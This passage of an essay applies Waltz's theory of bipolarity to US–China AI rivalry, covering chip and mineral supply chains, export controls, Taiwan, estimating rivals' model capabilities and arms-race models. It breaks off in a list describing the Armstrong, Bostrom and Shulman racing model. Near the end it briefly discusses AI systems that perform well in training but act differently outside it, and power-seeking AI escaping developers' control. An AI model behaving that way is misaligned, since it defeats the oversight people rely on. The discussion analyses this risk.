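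The weak point in this account is that leaders may profess a belief about attack and defence to justify a policy they already want. Christensen and Snyder report that in 1938 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, warned French politicians that attacking the German fortifications would mean another Somme, but told the British prime minister that a joint attack would surely succeed. He seems to have adjusted his military judgement to the policy he wanted. Christensen and Snyder concede this, but argue that the French did believe they could hold out with British help, since otherwise their guarantee to Poland would make no sense. That seems plausible, though the theory rests on two wars and a few governments.

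Their refinement makes the number of great powers a smaller part of the explanation for war in 1914. If the same five or six powers had put less faith in quick attacks, Germany might have let Austria-Hungary fight its own war. The refinement also supports Waltz's argument, because a world with two great powers should avoid both failures whether military technology favors attack or defense.

### Wars for minor allies

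The superpowers did fight for small allies, with the heaviest losses in Korea and Vietnam, but Waltz argued that they did so by choice, not because they needed those allies. The United States lost in Vietnam but remained a superpower, with the same rival and much the same margin of strength, so the war had not been necessary for its security. Germany in 1914 either had no such choice or believed it had none.

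Christensen and Snyder point out a tension in Waltz's argument. He says that a superpower can ignore trouble in minor countries because little is at stake, but also that it tends to overreact because nobody else will deal with the trouble. They think the first argument should take precedence, and that a sensible superpower would spend on an ally only in proportion to what the ally adds to its strength. Where governments spent far more, Christensen and Snyder blame domestic politics and mistaken ideas. They call bipolarity "an ameliorator rather than a panacea".

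A crisis over Taiwan shows how dangerous the mistakes could be. In August 1958 China began shelling Quemoy, a small island just off its coast that the government on Taiwan still held. The island added nothing to American strength, but American officials feared that losing it would bring down the government on Taiwan and shake other allies' confidence. The air force had plans to use nuclear weapons against Chinese airfields. Eisenhower gave only conventional support, and the shelling eased. He was free to hold back, as Waltz would expect. But the United States had come close to nuclear war over an ally it did not need, because it cared about its reputation as a protector. Waltz leaves reputation out when he measures what an ally contributes.

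### Oil, and the case for needing little from abroad

In chapter 7 of *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz made a parallel argument about trade. He thought that close contact gives states more to quarrel about, and that states which hardly deal with each other can hardly go to war. Many liberals believed instead that countries which depend on one another have good reason to keep the peace. Waltz pointed out that the bloodiest wars often take place between similar peoples whose affairs are closely connected. The European great powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914.

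Large countries need less from abroad because they have more at home. Waltz observes that the United States and the Soviet Union did a smaller share of their business abroad than Britain, France and Germany had done at the height of their power, and that they did very little of it with each other. Trade between the superpowers peaked in 1979 at about $4.5 billion.

Waltz judged a state's dependence less by whether it imported something than by how much harm it would suffer without it. His best example was oil. In 1973, by his figures, Middle East oil supplied about 2 per cent of the United States' energy and about 41 per cent of Western Europe's. When Arab producers cut exports that October to punish supporters of Israel, European governments and Japan quickly made statements friendly to the Arab side. The United States kept arming Israel and took charge of the peace talks. Waltz took this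 as proof that an independent country has more freedom to act and can use that freedom to calm a conflict.

The figures understate how much the embargo hurt Americans. Oil has a world price, which roughly quadrupled, so the United States suffered too, even though little of its oil came from the Gulf. European dependence may also have affected policy less than Waltz thought. The political scientist Roy Licklider studied the responses of the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, Japan and the United States and found that none of them significantly changed its policies. He thinks the embargo failed to coerce top decision-makers or put much political pressure on them, and that most limited attempts at outside coercion have the same problem. If he is right, a supplier has less influence over dependent customers than the percentages suggest. This matters for AI, where both leading powers depend heavily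 on imports.

### Who makes the parts of an AI industry

The United States and China are far less self-sufficient than the superpowers Waltz described. They traded about $580 billion in goods with each other in 2024, roughly thirty times the peak in American-Soviet trade after adjusting for inflation. In AI, both also depend on a few suppliers for parts they cannot make themselves.

American companies such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, design most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. It prints the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The fast memory beside the processor, called high-bandwidth memory, comes mostly from South Korea. China dominates the supply of refined minerals that factories need. Gallium is used in some specialised chips and power electronics, and rare earths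 are used in magnets and polishing materials for the wider electronics industry.

| Product | Main source | Approximate world share, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced logic chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | 90% |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | 80% |
| Refined gallium | China | 99% |
| Refined rare earths | China | 90% |

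The top three rows belong to friends of the United States, not to the United States itself. The American company Micron makes most of the remaining high-bandwidth memory, and American firms supply important parts of ASML's machines and most of the software for designing chips. In an October 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argue that each power is strong where the other is weak. The United States, they say, lacks minerals and has an ageing power grid, while China lacks advanced chips. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) carries the essay in Chinese.

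Waltz held that no third country could shift the balance between two superpowers. That is still roughly true of armies and economic output, but not of AI computing power. If the Netherlands sold EUV machines to China, or South Korea stopped selling memory to Nvidia, the gap in compute could change a great deal within a few years, whereas no NATO member had that kind of importance in 1976.

It is much less clear that these suppliers could use their importance as they liked. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt describe AI as an imperial technology, in which the two centres can grant or cut off other countries' access to chips, minerals and models. The Dutch case mostly supports them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it also restricted some older types of machine. China still bought over a third of ASML's output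 in 2024, so the company had a lot to lose. The United States could insist because ASML needs American components and the Netherlands needs American protection. It pressed Britain in much the same way over Suez in 1956, but at that time it didn't need anything that only Britain could make. Today it could lose part of its own AI industry in a quarrel with the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, so it has to press more carefully.

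A chip embargo also works more slowly than an oil embargo. A country burns its oil and needs more the next week, but chips already in a data centre keep working for years. A country that lost its supply of chips would keep its existing models but fall behind on the next generation. Because the largest data centres are growing so quickly, it would soon be hurt by the loss.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at its nearest point. China regards it as part of its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells it weapons but ended its defence treaty in 1980 and leaves open whether it would fight. Taiwan's value to Washington was largely political in 1958, but the island now makes the processors on which the American lead in AI depends. According to Huxiu's summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, TSMC is still irreplaceable.

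This makes Taiwan more like Austria-Hungary in 1914 than Waltz would have thought possible for so small an ally. Losing Taiwan would affect the United States' central competition with China, so Washington has a stronger reason to fight for it than it ever had for Quemoy. But Germany expected to need Austria-Hungary's army within weeks, whereas Taiwan supplies components, and the United States could fight a war, or decide not to, with the chips it already has. The United States also has leverage over Taiwan that Germany lacked over Austria-Hungary. It can limit arms sales or say openly that it won't defend the island if it declares independence.

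China would be unlikely to gain what the United States lost. Chip factories are delicate and need Dutch engineers, Japanese chemicals and American software to run, so a successful invasion would probably leave Beijing with idle factories. The invasion would more likely affect the AI balance by cutting off the supply to American companies. China would lose less in AI than they would, because export controls already keep it from buying the best Taiwanese chips, but it would still lose the many ordinary chips that its factories buy from Taiwan.

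Other American allies would have to decide how quickly to join in, and Christensen and Snyder's distinction helps explain their choice. If Taiwan looked likely to fall within days, Japan and Australia would have to commit themselves early or not at all. If it looked able to hold out for months, each could wait and hope that the others would defend it. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies the theory to America's allies in Asia and expects them to have less and less room to hedge between Washington and Beijing. He treats the region as multipolar. If only two great powers count, as the last section concluded, the allies' choices matter less to the outcome, but Japan's would still matter because American forces would depend on its bases.

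### Controls on chips, minerals and models

Both governments have used their positions in the supply chain against each other. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules the next year and added high-bandwidth memory to the ban in December 2024. But in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

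China responded by restricting mineral exports. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff fight, it extended licensing to seven rare earths, and within weeks some car factories abroad had to stop work for lack of rare-earth magnets. That October it announced far wider rules, which would have applied even to foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

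China's newest measures concern AI itself. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 technologies, 14 of which companies could not export and 26 of which they could export only with permission. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, 23 of the 40 relate to AI. China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, vital information networks or core government work. The draft also lists methods for designing chips in stacked layers, a way to get more performance without the smallest circuits.

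AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would control the deployment of some models abroad but would not restrict access through programming interfaces. These let foreign customers send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. Customers who use a model this way, rather than running their own copy, can lose access overnight, so the draft favours the kind of dependence that gives a supplier leverage. This may matter little in practice, since the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and other countries get Chinese AI mainly through open-weight models.

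Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that Beijing presents the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. This explanation has some merit. Analysts consulted by Global Times note that China used to mainly import technology and now exports it too, and a country starts to guard its inventions once it has some worth copying. But the draft appeared during an uneasy trade truce. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), the former American trade negotiator Wendy Cutler warns that Washington may soon retaliate with its own restrictions.

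Controls of this kind push the target towards internal balancing. American restrictions gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's chips even when those chips were worse, and gave the Chinese government a reason to fund domestic lithography. By late 2025 Chinese engineers had a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made working chips. The United States has subsidised chip factories at home, and TSMC expects to put about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity in Arizona. Washington is also paying for mines and refineries outside China.

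### Whether mutual dependence restrains both sides

The opposing view is that these dependencies keep the two powers careful. A war would cut China off from foreign chips and its largest customers, and would cut the United States off from Taiwanese processors and Chinese minerals. The United States and the Soviet Union had less to lose from a break in trade during the Cold War.

The events of 2025 offer some support. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent in April, China tightened controls on rare-earth exports, and in May both sides retreated. The same thing happened faster in October. China announced its wider mineral rules, Trump threatened another 100 per cent tariff, and by the end of the month the two governments had agreed to suspend their latest measures for a year. Both learned, in time to stop, that they could seriously damage each other's industry. China Money Network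 reports that after Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in 2026, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to start talks on AI.

This is evidence about restraint in a trade war, which is easier to stop than a shooting war because leaders can reverse a tariff quickly and lose little. Licklider's findings also suggest caution, because governments that refused to change important policies to secure oil may not change them to secure chips either. China cares more about Taiwan than any of the five countries he studied cared about the Arab-Israeli conflict. Waltz would add that the supply chain itself caused most of these quarrels between the two governments.

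Dependence restrains a government only while it expects the trade to continue, and both governments are trying to need each other less. The United States will probably end its dependence on Chinese minerals before China ends its dependence on foreign chips. Refining gallium and rare earths is dirty and unprofitable, but other countries know how to do it, and the world uses less than a thousand tonnes of new gallium a year, which a rich country could stockpile. ASML and its suppliers needed about two decades to turn EUV lithography from an experiment into a product, and China has to repeat that work and much else in the chip industry. China would then lose its best means of retaliating against chip controls while it still needed foreign chips.

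## Knowing who the opponent is and how strong it is

A government that relies on its own strength has to know how much strength it needs. Waltz thought that wars between great powers usually come from mistakes about this, as when a government attacks a country that turns out to have powerful friends, or fails to arm against one that turns out to be its enemy. He argued that two great powers make fewer such mistakes than five would, because each knows which country it has to fear and has only one other country's strength to measure.

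### The 1930s

Britain in the 1930s had trouble working out which enemy to prepare for. In December 1937 its chiefs of staff warned that they could not foresee a time when their forces could handle Germany, Italy and Japan at once. Britain needed battleships against Japan and aircraft against Germany. Countries also kept changing sides. Italy sent troops to the Austrian border in 1934 to warn Germany off, and two years later it was Germany's partner. The Soviet Union signed an alliance with France in 1935 and a pact with Hitler in 1939.

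This uncertainty encouraged the buck-passing that Waltz saw in those years. British and French leaders could hope that Germany would turn east and fight the Soviet Union, while Stalin could hope that Germany would wear itself out in the west. Neither hope was foolish, but together they allowed Hitler to deal with his neighbours one at a time. Hitler also miscalculated in 1939, when he expected Britain and France to abandon Poland as they had abandoned Czechoslovakia. After 1945, by contrast, no American president could expect a third country to hold back the Soviet Union.

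Uncertainty about the enemy explains only part of what went wrong, though. Waltz recalls the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin saying that calling for rearmament against Germany in 1935 would have lost his party the next election. Baldwin knew where the threat came from and still held back. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, distinguishes between governments that guess wrong because they lack facts and governments that disregard the facts they have, often because of domestic politics. Waltz never assumed that governments were rational, so on his own account clearer information should prevent only some of their errors. He could reply that voters also find a single rival easier to see, and point to American military spending, which roughly tripled in the three years after the Korean War began.

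British leaders also misjudged Germany's strength. In 1937 their planners feared that German bombers might kill 600,000 people in the first two months of a war. German bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War. The exaggerated estimate made Britain more willing to give way in 1938. The error had nothing to do with the number of great powers, since Britain was overrating a single country it had watched closely for years. Having only two great powers helps each one identify its opponent much more than it helps it judge that opponent's strength.

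### Whether uncertainty makes governments careful

Morgenthau and Morton Kaplan held the older view that a government should hesitate to attack when it can't tell who will side with its victim. In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), Kaplan set out rules that states in a balance-of-power system would follow. Among other things, they would stop fighting before they eliminated a major power, and would accept a defeated enemy as a partner again, because they might need its help against another state.

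Waltz gives a good example for this side. In 1898 British and French expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and the two countries came close to war. Waltz asks how they could have fought with Germany lurking in the background. A third power made both careful, much as Morgenthau would have predicted.

But uncertainty did not hold Germany back in 1914 or 1939. Morgenthau acknowledged that both Wilhelm II and Hitler refused to believe that Britain would join their enemies. His argument works only for leaders who assume the worst when they don't know what a third country will do, and leaders can also hope for the best.

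*Risk, Power Distributions, and the Likelihood of War* (1981), by the American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, criticises both sides mainly for their assumptions about how leaders respond to uncertainty. Suppose that a government values its present position at 50. Attacking a neighbour would leave it with 100 if a third power stays out and nothing if the third power joins in. It thinks the two outcomes equally likely, so attacking is worth 50 on average, the same as staying at peace. Faced with the same uncertainty, a leader who dislikes risk will keep the certain 50, while one who likes risk will attack. Morgenthau and Kaplan implicitly assumed cautious leaders and Waltz implicitly assumed some reckless ones, but Bueno de Mesquita saw no reason to expect all leaders to be alike. He concluded that the number of great powers should have no consistent effect on war, and he tested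 this prediction against the historical record.

His argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it may concede more to Waltz than he intended. One gambler is enough to start a war, and a world with more great powers has more chances of producing one. If each leader has a 10 per cent chance of being a gambler, then the chance of at least one is 19 per cent with two powers and 41 per cent with five. (Five powers also include more states that could band together to stop him.)

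In the example, even a cautious leader would attack if the government knew that the third power would stay out. Certainty prevents war only when the government is certain of meeting resistance, so Waltz's argument requires both that states know who their rival is and that the rival will respond.

### Why two rivals can still misjudge each other

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is a problem for Waltz because its basic model has only two states. Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, asks why they would fight, given that war destroys things they both value.

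Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the damage from fighting would be *a* for A and *b* for B. A then expects *p* − *a* from war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Any settlement in which A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both than fighting. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the damage to each side is 0.1, that range is 0.5 to 0.7.

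Disagreement about *p* can prevent a deal. If A puts its chances of winning at 80 per cent, it will insist on at least 0.7. If B thinks A's chances are only 50 per cent, it will concede at most 0.6, and no settlement satisfies both. In general, no deal is possible when A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than the combined costs of war.

Fearon argues that two governments may fail to agree on the odds of winning a war, even though they could in principle share what they know, because each has private information about its own strength and resolve and reasons to misrepresent it. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, while a strong one may hide its best weapon so that its opponent can't prepare a defence. In 1904 Russian leaders were confident that they could beat Japan, while Japanese planners secretly gave themselves about an even chance.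 The Japanese could not prove to the Russians that their chances were this good without revealing how they meant to fight. Japan attacked the Russian fleet by surprise and won the war.

Mearsheimer adds that governments often don't know how their own forces will perform in battle, let alone the enemy's. These difficulties remain when there are only two powers. A government with one rival can concentrate its spies and analysts on that rival, but this helps only if there is something to observe.

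### What satellites could count

In the late 1950s American intelligence had very little to observe. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in 1958 American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union might have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the estimate was down to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true figure was about four. Although there were only two great powers, each watching the other intently, the United States had overestimated the Soviet Union's stock of its most important weapon about a hundredfold.

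Satellites then brought the Cold War much closer to Waltz's description. A missile silo is a large concrete hole that takes many months to build and holds one missile, so analysts who counted silos had a good idea of how many missiles the other side could fire from them.

Other kinds of strength were harder to see. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence. The Soviet Union also employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme, whose laboratories looked like ordinary research institutes from above. Western governments did not grasp the programme's scale until one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. The buildings used for advanced AI are as conspicuous as missile silos, but the most important work inside them is research, which is hard to observe from above.

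### Testing the other side's models

Washington and Beijing have no doubt that they are each other's main competitor in AI. Open-weight models could make it hard to tell who launched a cyberattack, but even an unexplained attack wouldn't make either government doubt who its main competitor is.

American officials can also obtain working copies of Chinese models, which they could never do with Soviet missiles. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 standard tests. It downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own machines. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity than the best DeepSeek model, but the two were much closer on science and general knowledge. An American agency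 has an interest in finding American models ahead, but because DeepSeek's weights are public, anyone who doubts the result can repeat the tests.

Independent estimates fall in a fairly narrow range. Early in 2026, Epoch AI used an index of many benchmarks to calculate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Mozilla's estimate of four months and Ahmed's warning of nine fit that range. An uncertainty of several months is large in such a fast-moving field, but trivial compared with the uncertainty in the missile estimates of 1958. Beijing can assess American models a little less well, because it can send them questions but the leading American laboratories keep their weights private.

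Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models, however, as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing earns 25 per cent. The best model in 2020, GPT-3, scored 43.9 per cent. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93 per cent. Testers can write harder questions, but models soon approach the maximum on those too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A rival would most like to know about those abilities because they affect how quickly the next model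 arrives.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

A laboratory's best model is often one that it hasn't released. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's own researchers, while two other Anthropic models scored 54.8 and 50.3 per cent. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for holding it back. One is that releasing it might help competitors, which is a commercial version of the incentive to conceal that Fearon describes.

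Military uses would strengthen that incentive. A model that can find unknown flaws in an opponent's software is most useful while the opponent doesn't know which flaws it has found. A government that demonstrated this ability in order to deter a rival would prompt the rival to fix the flaws, a problem much like the one Japan faced in 1904.

In late 2026 the companies began to reveal more. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developers train it to solve problems and act as an assistant. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position but thought that shared safety measures mattered more.

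Anthropic followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), noted that laboratories rarely share such data and published Anthropic's own curve. The charts included three internal models from August, September and November. By the next morning in Beijing, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 had reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. China thus learned something important about American capability from a company's website. But a company can stop publishing at any time, and a secret government project would have no reason to publish at all. In a formal model of AI races, more information can also make the race more dangerous.

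The published figures are also difficult to interpret. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Jared Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

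The top three have almost the same loss but very different abilities, because OpenAI gave o1 and o3 much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below both o1 and o3. A rival who saw only the loss would rank the four models wrongly. The companies also measure loss on different texts, so the two curves don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead.

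Even people with inside access disagree about what such numbers mean. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Capability measures show no comparable acceleration, and researchers have not agreed on why.

Waltz assumed that a great power knew its own strength, which isn't certain in AI either. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes regular figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its compute. It says these would give governments and the public a better view of AI development. An American president in 1970 knew how many missiles the United States had, but the president today may have to ask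 several companies what their newest models can do. Officials who don't know how advanced American laboratories are can't judge how far behind the Chinese ones are.

### Inferring capability from compute

Satellites can photograph the enormous data centres that supply compute, much as they can photograph missile silos. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger, though rough, shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about chips this way. It is harder to infer the quality of the models from the number of chips.

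Anthropic's disclosures in December showed how badly outsiders had misjudged that step. Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, the number of individual calculations. As Faisal reports, Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms rather than more compute. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but concedes that it can't see their figures. If American companies don't know how much compute their competitors use, foreign intelligence analysts are unlikely to do much better without spies.

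A rough calculation shows why this matters for the contest with China. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training runs typically achieve around 40 per cent of that. At the central estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger could perform 10²⁶ calculations in about five weeks. At the bottom of Cottier and Bye's range, it would need less than three months. A site with a small fraction of the capacity of the world's largest therefore has enough compute for a training run on the scale of most of this year's Claude models. The developers using it may not know how to train so efficiently, and satellite images can't show whether they do.

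backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it covers the later stages of training. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the figure is for "most" models, so the very strongest may have used more. A laboratory also needs compute for the many experiments before a final training run, and for serving customers afterwards. A country's total compute doesn't show how good its models are, but it does show roughly how many copies of a model the country could run at once, which would matter a great deal in a war or a research effort.

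If officials think that a frontier model needs several times more compute than it does, those in the US will feel safer behind their chip controls than they should, and those in China may think they are further from the frontier than they are. Both governments will also find it harder to agree on limits if they can't tell how much training an ordinary data centre can support.

Estimates of AI capability also go out of date faster than counts of missile silos. A silo took many months to build, and one more made little difference to a force of a thousand. Anthropic's charts show three internal models in four months. An American assessment of Chinese AI that was accurate in spring could be wrong by autumn, even if no new data centre had opened.

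### Mistakes about allies and mistakes about strength

Waltz's claim that each of two great powers knows who its opponent is fits the US and China well. The United States will not mistake another country for its main challenger or wait for a third country to build a rival to Chinese AI, and China is in the same position. Those two mistakes account for much of what went wrong in the 1930s.

Waltz's claim about measuring strength was only partly true of the Cold War, and it is weaker for AI. Each government can judge the other's released models better than American intelligence could judge Soviet missiles before 1960. But neither can confidently judge the other's unreleased models, which are the most likely to produce a sudden lead. The most likely misjudgement between the United States and China therefore resembles Russia's in 1904 more than Hitler's in 1939, because each government knows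 exactly whom it faces but may be wrong about what its opponent can do.

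## Reacting to every move of the rival

Waltz expected a world with two great powers to be tense. When there were five or six, a government could leave a distant quarrel to whichever power was nearest. With two, he wrote, there are no peripheries. One side's gain, even in a remote part of Asia or Africa, looks like a loss to the other.

The competition spreads into domestic affairs. In his 1964 article, Waltz recalled that Richard Nixon, as vice president, hailed the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools as America's greatest victory in the Cold War. Americans also worried about growth rates, since officials in the 1950s believed the Soviet economy was growing about twice as fast as theirs. Waltz thought this worry was sensible. By his reckoning, three years of 5 per cent growth would add more to American output than the whole economy of Britain, France or West Germany, so growth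 was worth more than any ally.

But governments that watch each other this closely also respond to things that hardly matter. Waltz called this overreaction. He considered it the typical error in a world with two great powers, whereas miscalculation was typical in a world with several. He thought overreaction was the lesser evil because it "costs only money and the fighting of limited wars".

### Korea, Vietnam and Cuba

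In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive line in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded the South that June, and within a week the United States had ordered troops into a war that would kill between two and three million people. American planners had treated South Korea as unimportant until the Soviet side tried to take it.

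In Vietnam the United States fought for years over a poor country that could do little to change the balance of power, and between one and three million people died. The Philadelphia Society's *Morgenthau and Waltz* describes a 1967 article in which Waltz opposed the war, a position consistent with his theory.

Waltz defends overreaction as less dangerous than doing too little. In the 1930s Japan seized Manchuria and Italy conquered Ethiopia while the other great powers did little, and the world war that followed killed more than 60 million people. The Korean and Vietnam wars together killed at most about a tenth as many. If those wars really were necessary to avoid another world war, Waltz's verdict is defensible, though Koreans and Vietnamese suffered most of the harm.

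The word "only" is harder to defend, because nothing guaranteed that the wars would stay limited. In late 1950 American troops advanced towards the Chinese border, and China entered the Korean War. Soviet pilots then secretly fought American pilots over North Korea. The Soviet and American governments both kept quiet about it, since publicity would have created pressure to retaliate.

Overreaction also helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. The United States sped up its missile programmes in 1961, when many Americans still believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. It kept building after satellites showed that the Soviet Union was not, and eventually had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev, by then far behind, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to catch up. Waltz thought crises were normal in a two-power world and preferred a large crisis now to a small war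 later. That preference makes sense if governments can reliably end a crisis without fighting, but in October 1962 neither government was sure that it could.

### Whether more rivals would calm things down

Deutsch and Singer also argued that two great powers concentrate their attention on each other, but they concluded that this made two the most dangerous number of great powers. In their 1964 article, they counted the pairs of states that can deal with each other. N great powers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten.

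When there are more powers, each quarrel gets less attention, but there are also more pairs that could quarrel, which works against the benefit of divided attention. Suppose the danger of war between any two powers is proportional to the attention they give each other, and set the danger with only two powers at 1.

| Great powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Total danger |
|---|---|---|---|
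| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 33% | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |

On this assumption the total danger is N/2, which rises with every new power. Deutsch and Singer get the opposite result because they assume a minimum share of attention, below which a quarrel cannot become a war. If the minimum is 30 per cent, five powers are safe and four are not. Their argument depends heavily on this threshold, which would be very hard to measure. Even so, they expected systems of several powers to destroy themselves in the long run, and hoped mainly that a spread of power would gain time.

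Divided attention could also slow arms races. In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), Wayman traces this part of Deutsch and Singer's argument to the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson. In Richardson's model, each country builds arms in response to its rival's stock, while the expense of its own stock holds it back. If one of two powers adds 100 tanks, the other has to worry about all 100. If one of five powers adds 100 tanks and might use them against any of its four rivals, each rival might count only 25 as aimed at itself, and respond less.

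Divided attention helps when only one country starts building, but not when they all do. If a country's four rivals each add 100 tanks and it counts a quarter of each addition, it again faces 100. The same thing happens in Richardson's equations. Suppose each of N powers increases its arms at a rate of *k* times the average stock of its rivals, minus *a* times its own stock. If all have the same stock *x*, then each stock grows at (*k* − *a*)*x*, so the race runs out of control when *k* is greater than *a*, whatever the number of powers.

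In the undergraduate thesis *Modeling a Multipolar Arms Race*, Dresselhaus (2022) extended Richardson's model to several powers and found some balances that hold among several powers but break down when only two remain. In the simple linear version above, this can happen only if one power's arms reassure another, as an ally's would. A third power that everyone fears would not have this stabilizing effect.

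Deutsch and Singer also argued that in a world with more powers, an enemy on one issue is often an ally on another, so hostility is less likely to become total. Wayman gives the example of Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which backed opposite sides in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s but were both hostile to Israel. He also points out that governments can exploit such ties. The Soviet Union had little natural appeal in the Arab world, so it won friends there by arming states against Israel, which made the Arab-Israeli conflict worse.

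Like Waltz, Wayman distinguishes the number of great powers from the formation of blocs. He argues that by the early 1970s there were still two superpowers, but trade and diplomacy had begun to cut across the blocs. Deutsch and Singer's cross-cutting ties can therefore exist even with only two great powers, as long as other countries deal with both. Many countries do so in AI. A company in Brazil or the Gulf can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips. If Washington and Beijing forced such customers to choose between them, they would remove a restraint on their own rivalry.

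Deutsch and Singer noted that their argument left out radical changes in weapons. Waltz's view of overreaction has a similar gap. A country that rushes to build missiles wastes money but doesn't usually destroy itself, while rushing to build advanced AI might do harm on that scale to the builder and everyone else.

### A race in which haste is the danger

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing to superintelligence carries three dangers. The first two, losing the race and provoking a war, are familiar from older arms races. The third is new and is that developers might lose control of a system much more capable than they are. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they like, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so a system can perform well in training and then act quite differently outside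 it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Finding and fixing such problems takes time, so a laboratory in a race is tempted to cut this work short.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of this temptation.

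- There are *n* teams trying to build a very powerful AI first. Each has a level of skill, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
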